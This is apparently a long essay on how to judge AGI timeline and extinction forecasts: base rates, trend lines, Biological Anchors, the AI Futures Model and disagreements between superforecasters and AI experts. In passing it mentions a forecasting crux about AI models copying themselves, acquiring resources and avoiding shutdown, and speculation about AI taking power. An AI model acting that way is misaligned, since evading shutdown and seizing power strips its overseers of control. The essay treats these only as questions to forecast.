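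He averages the different versions, including a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible, and gets an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His low and high settings give 1% and 18% by 2036. He chose the weights by intuition and encourages readers to try their own. Sarma and colleagues describe the method's central estimates as running from the middle of this century to the 2030s, which is hard to reconcile with a 20% chance by 2100. They also value the method as a check on detailed models of AI progress, which is more reasonable because those models' errors may all have the same source.

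Forecasters who count trials by effort also have to decide whether a year of an AI system doing a researcher's work counts as a year of research, because the formula doesn't specify this. If they count it, the next few years may contain more trials than the whole history of the field.

### The evidence that the method leaves out

Davidson asks what a person should believe about AGI if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and received only yearly reports on the amount of AI research and the news that AGI had not arrived. The question is useful because it separates the base rate from other evidence, but few people would want advice from someone who had no other information.

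The calendar version counts 2021 to 2026 as six more failures, which lowers the ten-year chance from 2.68% to 2.64% when *m* = 300. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 and published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, but the formula would give the same answer if AI had made no progress in those years. Davidson acknowledges that the method excludes evidence about how close AGI is and how quickly researchers are approaching it, which some people consider the most important evidence. When he wrote, he thought this omission made the method's near-term forecasts too high, because AI systems were so far from AGI. That reason for lowering the forecasts is now much weaker, and they may even be too low.

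The method also assumes that the chance of success is the same in every trial. A project that has to complete several steps in order has almost no chance at first and a better one later. Davidson tested models of this kind and found that after a few decades their yearly chances were within a factor of two of his own. The results were close because the number of remaining steps is uncertain in these models. Someone with good reason to think that only one step is left, or twenty, would get a very different answer, but that reason would have to come from knowing something about AI.

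Finally, the judgments behind *m* are too rough to reflect small changes in the definition of AGI. A person using a list of past inventions to choose between 1/100 and 1/1,000 could hardly say whether the number was for machines that can do every task or every occupation, though surveyed researchers expect these milestones to be decades apart.

### How far a base rate can take a forecaster

By Bayes' theorem, a forecaster who starts from *m* = 2 and wants to defend a credence of 0.5 in AGI by the end of 2036 needs evidence that is about 7 times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it is not. The evidence has to be 17 times as likely from *m* = 100, and 37 times from *m* = 300. These are demanding requirements, but two or three independent pieces of good evidence could meet any of them. The choice between these classes matters fairly little to a forecaster who has such evidence, but otherwise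 it largely determines the forecast.

Base rates are therefore modestly useful for judging how much other evidence a forecast needs. A person who says AGI is likely within a year or two can't rely on the history of technology and needs strong evidence about AI itself. A person who puts the chance over the next ten years at one in a thousand also needs strong evidence, since none of Davidson's reference classes supports a number that low.

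Calculating a base rate can't qualify anyone to forecast AGI, because anyone can do the arithmetic in a minute. The skill would have to lie in choosing the reference class, and nobody has a record of choosing the right one for an event like this. Wider classes do contain past events, but we have no tested way to choose among them. The sceptic's second premise, that nobody has evidence of success at predicting this kind of event, therefore still holds.

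A forecaster can still earn some trust by committing to several reference classes before working out what they imply, and by including some that go against their own view. This at least avoids reference class tennis. Davidson comes close to this standard, although he sometimes adjusted his inputs when the resulting forecast looked unreasonable. He ended with a range of 1% to 18% and warned that other people using the same method would get different results.

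## Models and trend lines in place of precedent

An astronomer who predicts an eclipse does not have to choose a reference class. She knows where the sun, moon and earth are and how they move, so it doesn't matter how often eclipses have darkened Santa Fe before. Some forecasters hope to do the same for AGI with a model of technological progress:

1. A person who understands what causes an event can predict it without knowing how often such events happen.
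2. The best models of AI progress capture the causes of AGI well enough.
3. So the people who use these models can predict when AGI will arrive.

Premise 1 holds for eclipses because the laws of motion don't change, astronomers can measure positions precisely, and small measurement errors cause only small errors in the predicted date. Astronomers have also tested these laws on planets, comets and thousands of earlier eclipses, so even this prediction rests on past success with the laws, though not with the particular event. That partly answers the sceptic, who asked for success at predicting the same kind of event, because events that look different can be of the same kind if they obey the same laws.

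Even a very accurate model can fail where its laws don't quite hold. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate the position of an unknown planet, and observers found Neptune within a degree of it. In 1859 he proposed another unknown planet to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers looked for it for decades, but it doesn't exist. Newton's law of gravity is slightly wrong so close to the sun, and astronomers couldn't have learned that from Le Verrier's success with Neptune.

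### Why a trend does not justify its own continuation

Most models of AI progress rely on trends, and none contains laws as well tested as Newton's. One such trend is in the "time horizon" of AI models, which METR defines by how long the tasks they can complete take humans. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-4 could complete four-minute programming tasks in March 2023, and Claude Opus 4.6 could complete twelve-hour ones in February 2026. METR plots time horizons on a logarithmic scale, where each step up multiplies the value by the same amount, so steady doubling appears as a straight line.

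More than one trend line fits the data. *METR Time Horizons* sets out three continuations: METR's original estimate of a doubling every 7 months, the 3.5-month doubling seen in more recent models, and a return from the faster rate to the slower one by the end of 2026. The table applies each to the twelve-hour figure.

| Continuation | Task length in February 2028 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | About 3 weeks of full-time work |
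| Doubling every 3.5 months | About 8 months |
| Every 3.5 months until the end of 2026, then every 7 | About 9 weeks |

Every measurement from before the break supports unbroken 3.5-month doubling and the continuation with a break equally well, though the latter may look contrived.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the general form of this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Call a thing "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If past examples were enough to justify a prediction, they would justify expecting emeralds first dug up after that date to be blue just as much as they would justify expecting them to be green.

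Goodman argued that "green" is simpler than "grue" only for people who start with the word "green". Our definition of "grue" mentions a date, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would need a date to define "green". Whether a trend is straight similarly depends on the choice of axis. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI capability, unlike temperature, has no scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of change. A line that is straight in doublings of hours bends upwards in plain hours, and almost any rising curve looks straight on a suitably stretched axis.

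Goodman thought we should prefer terms that people have often used in successful predictions. By that standard, "doubling time" has some support from its use with computer chips, but so do the S-shaped curves used to describe epidemics and the spread of new products. Statistical tests also help a little in choosing a curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the measures. This method eliminates curves that describe the past badly, but it can't distinguish between curves that differ only in the future.

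### Facts that support a trend

In *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), the philosopher John Norton argues that whether an induction is good depends on facts about its subject. If a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, we can conclude that all bismuth does, but an argument of the same form fails for a few samples of wax that melt at 91°C. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally melt at the same temperature, while "wax" covers many different mixtures. Critics object that we know such facts only through earlier inductions, which need facts of their own. Norton agrees but doubts that this is a problem, since scientists can examine each of those facts in turn.

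On this view, a forecaster who extends a trend should be able to say what keeps it going and how long that will last. For computing power, this includes companies' budgets, orders for chips and data centres under construction, which outsiders can partly see a few years ahead. The same facts show that the trend must end, since a billion dollars, tripled every year for ten years, comes to about $59 trillion, roughly half of what the world produces in a year.

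The evidence for the time-horizon trend is much less clear, and the trend may hold only for tasks that a computer can grade. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the trend with OpenAI's data on real work inside the company. From June to October, the length of task that AI completed there with 80% success grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

AGI also makes it harder to extrapolate any trend in AI progress. Until recently, people did nearly all the research behind that progress, and their number grew fairly steadily. AGI is the point at which AI can do that research itself. A forecaster who extends a trend line through AGI is therefore relying on the research being done by a steadily growing number of people, which AGI would end.

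The data may not reveal a change in the trend in time. Suppose some measure of AI takes six months to double. If the pace stays constant, it will double ten times in five years. If AI speeds up research slightly, so that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, even infinitely many doublings would take only 6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 60 months, and the curve would become vertical at five years. Yet the fourth doubling would come only about three months earlier than at the constant pace, a difference that noisy test scores could easily hide. Some limit would stop the curve before it became vertical, but the early data don't show where.

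### What went wrong with Biological Anchors

The most influential AI forecast of the early 2020s tried to avoid relying on a single trend. Ajeya Cotra wrote the report, known as Biological Anchors, for Open Philanthropy in 2020. Its method has four steps:

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train AGI with the methods of 2020, by comparison with biology. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in its first 32 years. All the brains in our evolutionary history performed very roughly 10⁴¹. Cotra gave weights to several such "anchors" and combined them.
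2. Lower the requirement each year to allow for better algorithms.
3. Estimate how much computation a developer could afford each year, from the price of computation and the amount companies would spend.
4. Find the year in which a developer can afford what AGI requires. Because the first step gives a range of possibilities, the last one gives a probability for each year.

The median date was 2053. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that this date no longer seems plausible, although most of the reasoning behind it has held up. The article relies on a 2025 review in which John Crox compared the forecast's inputs with newer data from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra came close on spending and the price of computation, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. But she expected algorithmic efficiency to grow by about 30% a year, and it actually grew by about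 200%, which means it tripled each year.

Suppose AGI needs a trillion times as much effective computation as GPT-3 used in 2020, and computing power grows 3.6-fold a year, as in Epoch's data. If algorithmic efficiency improves by 30% a year, effective computation grows 4.7-fold a year and reaches the required level in about 18 years. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, it takes less than 12. The effect on Cotra's own date was probably larger, because she expected spending growth to slow eventually, so more of the increase would have to come from algorithms.

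Cotra's figure came mainly from one paper on image recognition. It found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 68% a year. Cotra then lowered this rate, reasoning that researchers can directly optimise their programs for a simple test but could not do so for AGI. Her reasoning was sensible, but the adjustment went in the wrong direction. Later research found that the measured rate varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and matching AlexNet was an easy task.

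Cotra had warned readers that she had spent the least time on the model's treatment of algorithmic progress, and that many of them would want to change her assumptions. So she had more authority on some parts of the report than on others. She had good reasons for her views on computing power and was largely right, but the date she forecast could be no more reliable than her assumptions about algorithmic progress. Anyone who read the warning could have known this in 2020, but many people may have heard only "the 2050s".

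Because Cotra wrote down her assumptions, Crox could find the faulty one and replace it, which nobody can do with a hunch. The repaired model may still be unreliable, because the biological comparisons in the first step remain untested. Nobody has built AGI and measured what it took. According to Astral Codex Ten, these comparisons fit how far AI still seems to have to go, but that is only an impression.

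### Computing power and algorithms

Recent disclosures make algorithmic progress look even more important. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to OpenAI's December 2026 publication of data on its training runs by writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in AI capabilities. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Extending Epoch's 3.6-fold yearly growth in training compute from GPT-3 would give about 2 × 10²⁶ operations for that year.

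Outsiders had generally assumed larger numbers, which also led them to underestimate algorithmic progress. They can't observe that progress directly, so they calculate it as the improvement that computing power doesn't account for. If they think a model took 4 × 10²⁶ operations when it took 10²⁶, they attribute to computing power a fourfold gain that came from algorithms. This doesn't change their estimate of total progress, but it does change the forecast, because the two trends rest on different evidence. Chip orders and building permits provide some evidence about computing power in 2028. There is no comparable evidence about ideas that nobody has had yet, and AI increasingly helps to produce those ideas.

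Kaplan also shows that scaling laws, among the best-established regularities in AI, support fewer conclusions than many people thought. These laws relate computing power to "pretraining loss", a measure of how well a model predicts text before developers train it for particular kinds of work. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than any of them but scores 137. Most of the difference in scores comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. A forecaster can therefore rely on a correct scaling law and still be wrong about what AI will be able to do.

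Computing power still matters, and Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Its contribution is also hard to separate from that of algorithms. Davidson explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In a hypothetical example, an algorithm improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10²⁰ operations and fourfold in a run of 10²⁵. He thinks the effect is small given how companies probably measure progress, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

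### The AI Futures Model and its surprise

The AI Futures Project's model includes a feedback that a straight trend line leaves out, in which better AI does more of the research. The original version extended METR's time horizons to estimate how capable AI would have to be to replace a company's programmers, and converted that estimate into effective computation. It then simulated progress towards that level. The Project runs the model many times with inputs drawn from ranges it thinks plausible, and the model's probability that something happens by a given date is the share of runs in which it does. *Over eight months of progress in two* shows how much one input can matter. If the time horizon doubles every month and the other inputs keep their default values, the model has the Superhuman AI Researcher arriving in January 2027.

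In November 2026 METR gave Lifland and colleagues' forecasting model an unusually direct test. METR used index scores for Anthropic's released and unreleased models to estimate that the models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* It ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues used these two figures to derive a 1.7-fold speed-up. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given that speed-up less than a 4% chance.

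Other specialists were surprised too. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

Suppose a reader thought the model 80% likely to be sound before seeing this result. A speed-up this large has a 4% chance if the model is sound, and the reader gives it a 30% chance if the model is not. If METR is right, the probability that the model is sound falls to (0.8 × 0.04) ÷ (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.3), or about 35%.

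METR's estimate may not be right, though. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. In 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the philosopher Toby Ord also gets 1.4, but by attributing a one-off jump to one model's unusually large training run.

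In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of short posts begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist accepts the acceleration but proposes another cause. He or she points out that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reinforcement learning, and that nobody credited AI assistance then. Anthropic's scores show a similar break in late 2025, perhaps because the same technique took effect there a year later. If reinforcement learning is the cause, progress should continue at the new pace, but if AI assistance is the cause, progress may well keep accelerating. The published scores fit both explanations, just as the emeralds fit both "green" and "grue".

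Norton would look for facts about what changed inside Anthropic. METR had access to many of them, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cautions that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that METR's conclusion rests mainly on that evidence and not on the scores. This is a good reason to take the conclusion seriously, but readers then have to trust METR's judgment, and a model was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

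Even if the figure is right, interpreting it requires another model. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that doubling overall progress takes far more than doubling researchers' speed. Computing power did not accelerate, so algorithms must have improved two to three times as fast as before. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, discoveries grow with the square root of labour, and researchers must work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to roughly ten times because each new idea is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve times. However, the square root is a convenient assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. To make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, labour would have to increase 3.7-fold if its exponent were 0.7 instead of 0.5, and 21-fold if it were 0.3.

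After the surprise, Lifland and colleagues kept the model and its input ranges but discarded every simulated history that didn't match METR's estimate. The remaining histories gave a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. This calculation is legitimate if the model is sound, but the surprise is evidence that it isn't. The remaining histories were also the ones the authors had considered least likely, so they may depend on odd combinations of inputs. The authors looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, which is somewhat reassuring, although most of them also use data from Anthropic.

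Kokotajlo and his colleagues deserve credit for including the feedback before anyone had measured it at this strength. But they underestimated how quickly it would grow, and the date depends on that growth rate. Because they got the mechanism right, they were qualified to say what to watch, but much less qualified to say when the transition would happen. It is also unclear how far the feedback will go. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate its own research, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards, because experiments could still run short of computing power.

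AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that vibes with modelling are better than vibes alone. That is probably true for people who treat the model as one piece of evidence. It is less clear that added complexity improves forecasts, since simply extending a trend did as well as individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent experts challenge the assumptions of influential AI models and compare the models' predictions with outcomes, as happens with climate models.

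### The chance that the model is wrong

In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly treated one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb as inert. Allowing for uncertainty in the other inputs would not have accounted for the error, because the calculation left out that lithium's reaction.

Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed a way to allow for such errors in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper on small risks of very large disasters. The total probability of an event *X* is

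P(*X*) = P(*X* | model sound) × P(model sound) + P(*X* | model unsound) × P(model unsound)

Suppose a model gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving within some period. A reader is 80% confident in the model and would put the chance at 30% without it. The total is 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.068, or 6.8%. Almost nine-tenths of that comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. If the modeller refined the calculation until it gave one in a million, the total would fall only to 6%. The reader would need to be nearly 97% confident in the original model to bring the total down to 2%.

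The same limit applies to confident predictions that AGI is near. If a model gives a 95% chance, and the reader's trust in the model and alternative estimate are the same as before, the total probability is 82%. A model's extreme number can move a reader's estimate a long way, but only as far as the reader has grounds to trust the model.

It is difficult to find grounds for trusting a model of AI progress. Astronomers can point to centuries of successful predictions from the same laws, but models of AI progress have existed for only a few years, and the two best known each had an important surprise. The estimate for the case where the model is unsound has to come from another source, such as base rates or surveys of experts, so the model can supplement those methods but can't replace them.

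### Forecasts that change the outcome

Technological forecasts, unlike forecasts of eclipses, can affect what they predict. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years. Chip makers came to treat "Moore's law" as a schedule. From the 1990s they published joint roadmaps of what each part of the industry had to achieve to keep up with it, and a company that planned for slower progress could expect to lose to its rivals.

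The industry's belief in the trend therefore helped keep it going. Moore may have understood chips very well, but his successful forecast is weaker evidence of that understanding than an astronomer's would be, because people worked to make his come true. Companies that believed in the trend could spend more on each new generation of chips, but the size of atoms limited how far they could shrink transistors, and progress eventually slowed.

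A forecast that AGI is near may speed its arrival by attracting money, or delay it by leading governments and companies to slow down. Lifland and colleagues published their dates for 2027 together with a call to pause or slow development. If people slow development in response, the forecast may turn out wrong because they believed it.

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that a forecaster can sometimes allow for such reactions. If the chance of the event changes smoothly with the published probability, at least one probability will still be correct after publication. Suppose the chance of AGI by some date is 0.2 plus 0.6 times the probability the forecaster announces. Then 50% is the only accurate announcement, because 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5.

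Real reactions may be more abrupt. If investors pay for the necessary data centres only when the forecast is above 50%, the chance might be 70% with their money and 20% without it. A forecast of either 70% or 20% would then be right if investors believed it, so accuracy could not show which forecaster understood the technology better. If governments instead stop development whenever the forecast is above 50%, and the chance is 20% with their intervention and 70% without it, even someone who understands everything about AI cannot publish an accurate probability.

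## Whom to believe when forecasters disagree

A reader who can't judge the models can look at what informed people believe, but they disagree widely on the largest question about AI, whether it will cause human extinction. In the 2022 existential risk tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. Alexander, who wrote the post, had previously put the chance of extinction through AI at 33%, so both figures looked low to him.

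Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although the organisers paid them for persuading one another. In comments on the announcement, some participants blamed the format, because they had to argue in writing, the notes were often hasty, and feedback could take more than a week. Karger and colleagues suggest that four months of discussion should have moved people who were weighing the evidence impartially, so participants may have mainly looked for support for what they already believed, especially since no outcome would prove them wrong for decades. The participants most worried about AI also overestimated how worried the others were.

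### A search for questions that would settle it

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more time. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mainly safety researchers and people who knew the subject well (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). In the tournament, all the sceptics had put the chance of extinction through AI below 1%. The new question was about "existential catastrophe", meaning either extinction or a collapse that left the human population tiny or very poor for at least a million years.

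The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's views. In a survey at the end, both groups described the other side's best arguments much as that side did, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed. But the sceptics' median estimate rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously.

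Such small changes in belief may be normal. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars in other fields who had worked with their opponents in this way. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they hadn't, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

The table shows the two groups' median answers to some of the questions.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
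|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe through AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| World economy grows by over 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| AI causes extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
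| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Both groups expected something close to AGI this century. They disagreed about how quickly it would change the world and whether it would develop goals that led it to kill people. The definition of existential catastrophe may also explain some of the gap. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study expected AI to take power in ways that left many people alive, and thought the definition covered only about a quarter of such takeovers. But the groups also disagreed widely about the chance of AI killing most people.

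The participants' main task was to find "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In a typical pair, the sceptic, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake, starts at 0.2%, and the concerned participant, Yael, starts at 22.9%. If the answer is yes, Blake's estimate will rise to 0.22% and Yael's to 30.5%, so they will disagree more. If it is no, Yael's will fall to 19.4%. The average gap, weighted by the probability of each answer, is 21.5 percentage points, about 5% smaller than the original 22.7.

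Even these modest figures may be unreliable, because people find it hard to say how they would react to future events. One question was about AIs killing large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. This was one of the outcomes that would worry concerned participants most when they spent about ten minutes on the question, but when they spent about an hour on it, their median answer was that the killings would reduce their worry.

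The groups also disagreed about whose opinions count as evidence. The concerned group thought it would be very informative to know whether leading alignment researchers, who work on making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, would halve their own estimates of the risk. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question said the answer would not change their estimate at all. The sceptics found it most informative to ask whether superforecasters would become more worried, which mattered much less to the concerned group.

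The underlying disagreement is about which outcome to expect by default. The sceptics think that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group thinks that many things have to go right for it to survive. To illustrate with invented numbers, if extinction requires five steps with a 30% chance each, its probability is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If survival requires five things with an 80% chance each, the probability of extinction is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The arithmetic is sound in both cases, but the starting points differ. The sceptics start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group starts from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. This is another case of the reference class problem, which the two groups didn't resolve in 80 hours of discussion.

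### Whether to split the difference

In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), the philosopher David Christensen considers a simpler case. Two friends, who are usually right and equally often, work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen argues that each should now be about as confident in the other's answer as in their own. This is the conciliatory view of disagreement between epistemic peers, people who are equally likely to be right about the matter.

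Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) argues that when two people consider each other equally reliable, each should give the other's opinion as much weight as her own. Suppose two friends consider each other equally good at arithmetic, but whenever they disagree, one of them decides that she is probably right. After a hundred disagreements, she would have to conclude that she is much better at arithmetic than her friend, although she has never checked an answer. That is clearly unreasonable, so she shouldn't favour her own answer when they disagree.

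Thomas Kelly objects in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) that splitting the difference ignores the evidence the peers were assessing. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.2, and one person has that credence while the other misreads the evidence and has a credence of 0.8. On the conciliatory view, both should move to 0.5, as if they had reasoned equally well. Kelly thinks the person who read the evidence correctly has better reason to stay near 0.2, although that person should still give the disagreement some weight.

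Kelly seems right that good reasoning doesn't become worthless because someone else reasoned badly. But his view is hard for the forecasters themselves to apply, because the one who misread the evidence also feels that they read it correctly. It is no easier for an outsider to apply, since someone who could tell whether Blake or Yael had reasoned better about AI wouldn't need to rely on either of them.

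A different problem for the conciliatory view is deciding who is a peer. Christensen requires people to judge each other's competence without relying on the reasoning in dispute. Safety researchers who put the risk at 20% and superforecasters who put it at 0.1% therefore can't dismiss each other because of those estimates. The friends at the restaurant can use their past results at mental arithmetic. Superforecasters and experts had similar overall accuracy in the tournament, which is some reason to treat them as peers, but none of the settled questions tested whether anyone could predict extinction.

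Suppose one forecaster has an excellent record on elections and wars, and another has spent ten years training AI models. The first probably knows more about how governments react to threats, and the second about what AI will be able to do. A forecast of extinction depends on both. Calling them peers because their advantages are roughly equal requires knowing how much each kind of knowledge matters, which is part of what they disagree about.

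Elga illustrates a similar difficulty with Ann and Beth, who take opposite sides on abortion and disagree about many related moral and factual questions. If Ann sets aside everything they dispute, too little remains for her to judge how reliable Beth is, so she has no reason to regard Beth as a peer. The sceptics and the concerned group are in much the same position, because they disagree about theoretical arguments, base rates and how well societies respond to danger. Elga's view therefore allows them to keep disagreeing, though it gives neither side a reason to think its own position is right.

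*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann. If two rational people start from the same prior probabilities, and each one's current credence and rationality are common knowledge between them, their credences must be equal. Forecasters of AI don't meet these conditions, because they start from different priors and many of them doubt the other side's reasoning. Their disagreement therefore doesn't prove that anyone is irrational, but they can't all be close to the truth.

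### When agreement is evidence

Agreement among forecasters should make it easier to know whom to believe, but how much easier depends on how they came to agree.

Suppose a forecaster has a 60% chance of predicting AGI by 2040 if it is coming by then, and a 30% chance if it is not. One such prediction is 2-to-1 evidence for AGI by 2040. If ten people make it independently, the ratios multiply to 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1. If nine of the ten just repeat the first, the evidence is still only 2 to 1, because they would have repeated the prediction whether or not it was true. Goldman makes this point about the followers of a guru, whose number is no evidence of whether the guru is right.

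Most real cases lie in between. Suppose each of the nine separately checked the first forecaster's argument, and would endorse a correct forecast 90% of the time and a mistaken one 60% of the time. Each endorsement then multiplies the ratio by 1.5, for a total of 2 × 1.5⁹, or about 77 to 1. So people who share a source can still add evidence, provided they would have been less likely to agree if the source had been wrong.

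When AI forecasters from the same group agree about extinction, their agreement is probably much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters, because they share backgrounds or methods and were sometimes selected for their views. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that about 42% of the experts in its tournament had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. For the follow-up study, staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, referred many of the concerned participants, and the institute chose the sceptics from people who had already given low estimates. Superforecasters also share habits, such as starting from base rates.

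People in the same community may have joined it because they found its arguments convincing. But people who examined the arguments and rejected them are less likely to appear in a sample of AI safety experts, so an outsider can't easily tell how many there are. Experts also dropped out of the tournament much more often than superforecasters did (51% against 19%). If the less worried experts were more likely to leave, those who stayed would agree with each other more than experts in general do.

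The wording of a question can also create agreement among forecasters by biasing all their answers in the same direction. When the institute asked members of the public to estimate the chance of extinction as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", their estimates were about a million times lower than when it asked for percentages. The effect is probably smaller for experts and superforecasters, though nobody seems to have measured it.

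### The dispute over deference

Gregory Lewis's *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* (2017) argues that even people who have studied a subject should defer almost entirely to others. They should adopt the view that the best-qualified people hold on balance, and count themselves as at most one of those people. Lewis's reason is that a person's own conclusion is one opinion among many, and the fact that it is theirs doesn't make it more likely to be true. They can still think for themselves and say how things look to them, as long as they keep this separate from what they believe after taking everyone else into account.

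Yudkowsky rejected this kind of modesty in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, published the same year. His best argument is that a consensus deserves trust only when somebody would gain by correcting it. Anyone who knows a share price is too low can make money by buying, so an amateur should doubt that they have spotted a mistake in the price. But Japan's central bankers did not lose money when their policy was too tight, and Yudkowsky thinks he was right to side with the economists who criticised them. He also points out that a modest person must still use their own judgment to decide whose views to count.

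Nobody can make money by correcting an estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100, so by Yudkowsky's test no consensus on that question deserves much trust, whether among superforecasters or AI safety researchers. That weakens Lewis's case for deferring, but it doesn't make anyone's private view more reliable, and people who wrongly believe they have seen through a consensus feel as sure as those who are right.

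In 2026 Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, argued that people should give very little weight to superforecasters' views on AI. He would defer to someone with a visible track record in the exact subject, or to a member of a field like mathematics, which weeds out people who are often wrong. He would also defer to someone whose arguments kept changing his mind, or to someone honest and much smarter than he is. He thinks superforecasters meet none of these conditions for AI, since they have repeatedly underestimated its progress on benchmarks and most of those he has talked to know little about it. He adds that when everyone defers, errors spread through a group and fewer people come up with new ideas.

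The best reply in the comments was that nobody meets Larsen's first condition either. The effects of AI depend on regulation, on how fast businesses adopt it and on the technology itself, and no one has a proven record on all of these together. The commenter suggested starting from the superforecasters' view and moving towards the view of people who have done better, moving further the more the questions they got right resemble the one at issue. Others have similarly argued that extinction through AI would involve a struggle between humans and machines, which is partly a question about politics and war. Larsen can answer that the choice of base rate matters most, and that AI is more like a new species than a new product. But the superforecasters dispute this, so it isn't a neutral reason to discount them.

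Suppose a reader is 80% confident that superforecasters are the better guide to extinction through AI, and otherwise trusts the experts. Weighting the tournament medians gives 0.8 × 0.38% + 0.2 × 3%, or about 0.9%. The benchmark results favoured the experts' view of AI by perhaps 3 to 1. If that ratio applies in full to the extinction forecasts, the odds on the superforecasters fall from 4 to 1 to 4 to 3, and the reader's estimate rises to about 1.5%. If skill at predicting benchmarks is only weakly related to skill at predicting extinction, and the ratio is only 1.3 to 1, the estimate rises to about 1.0%.

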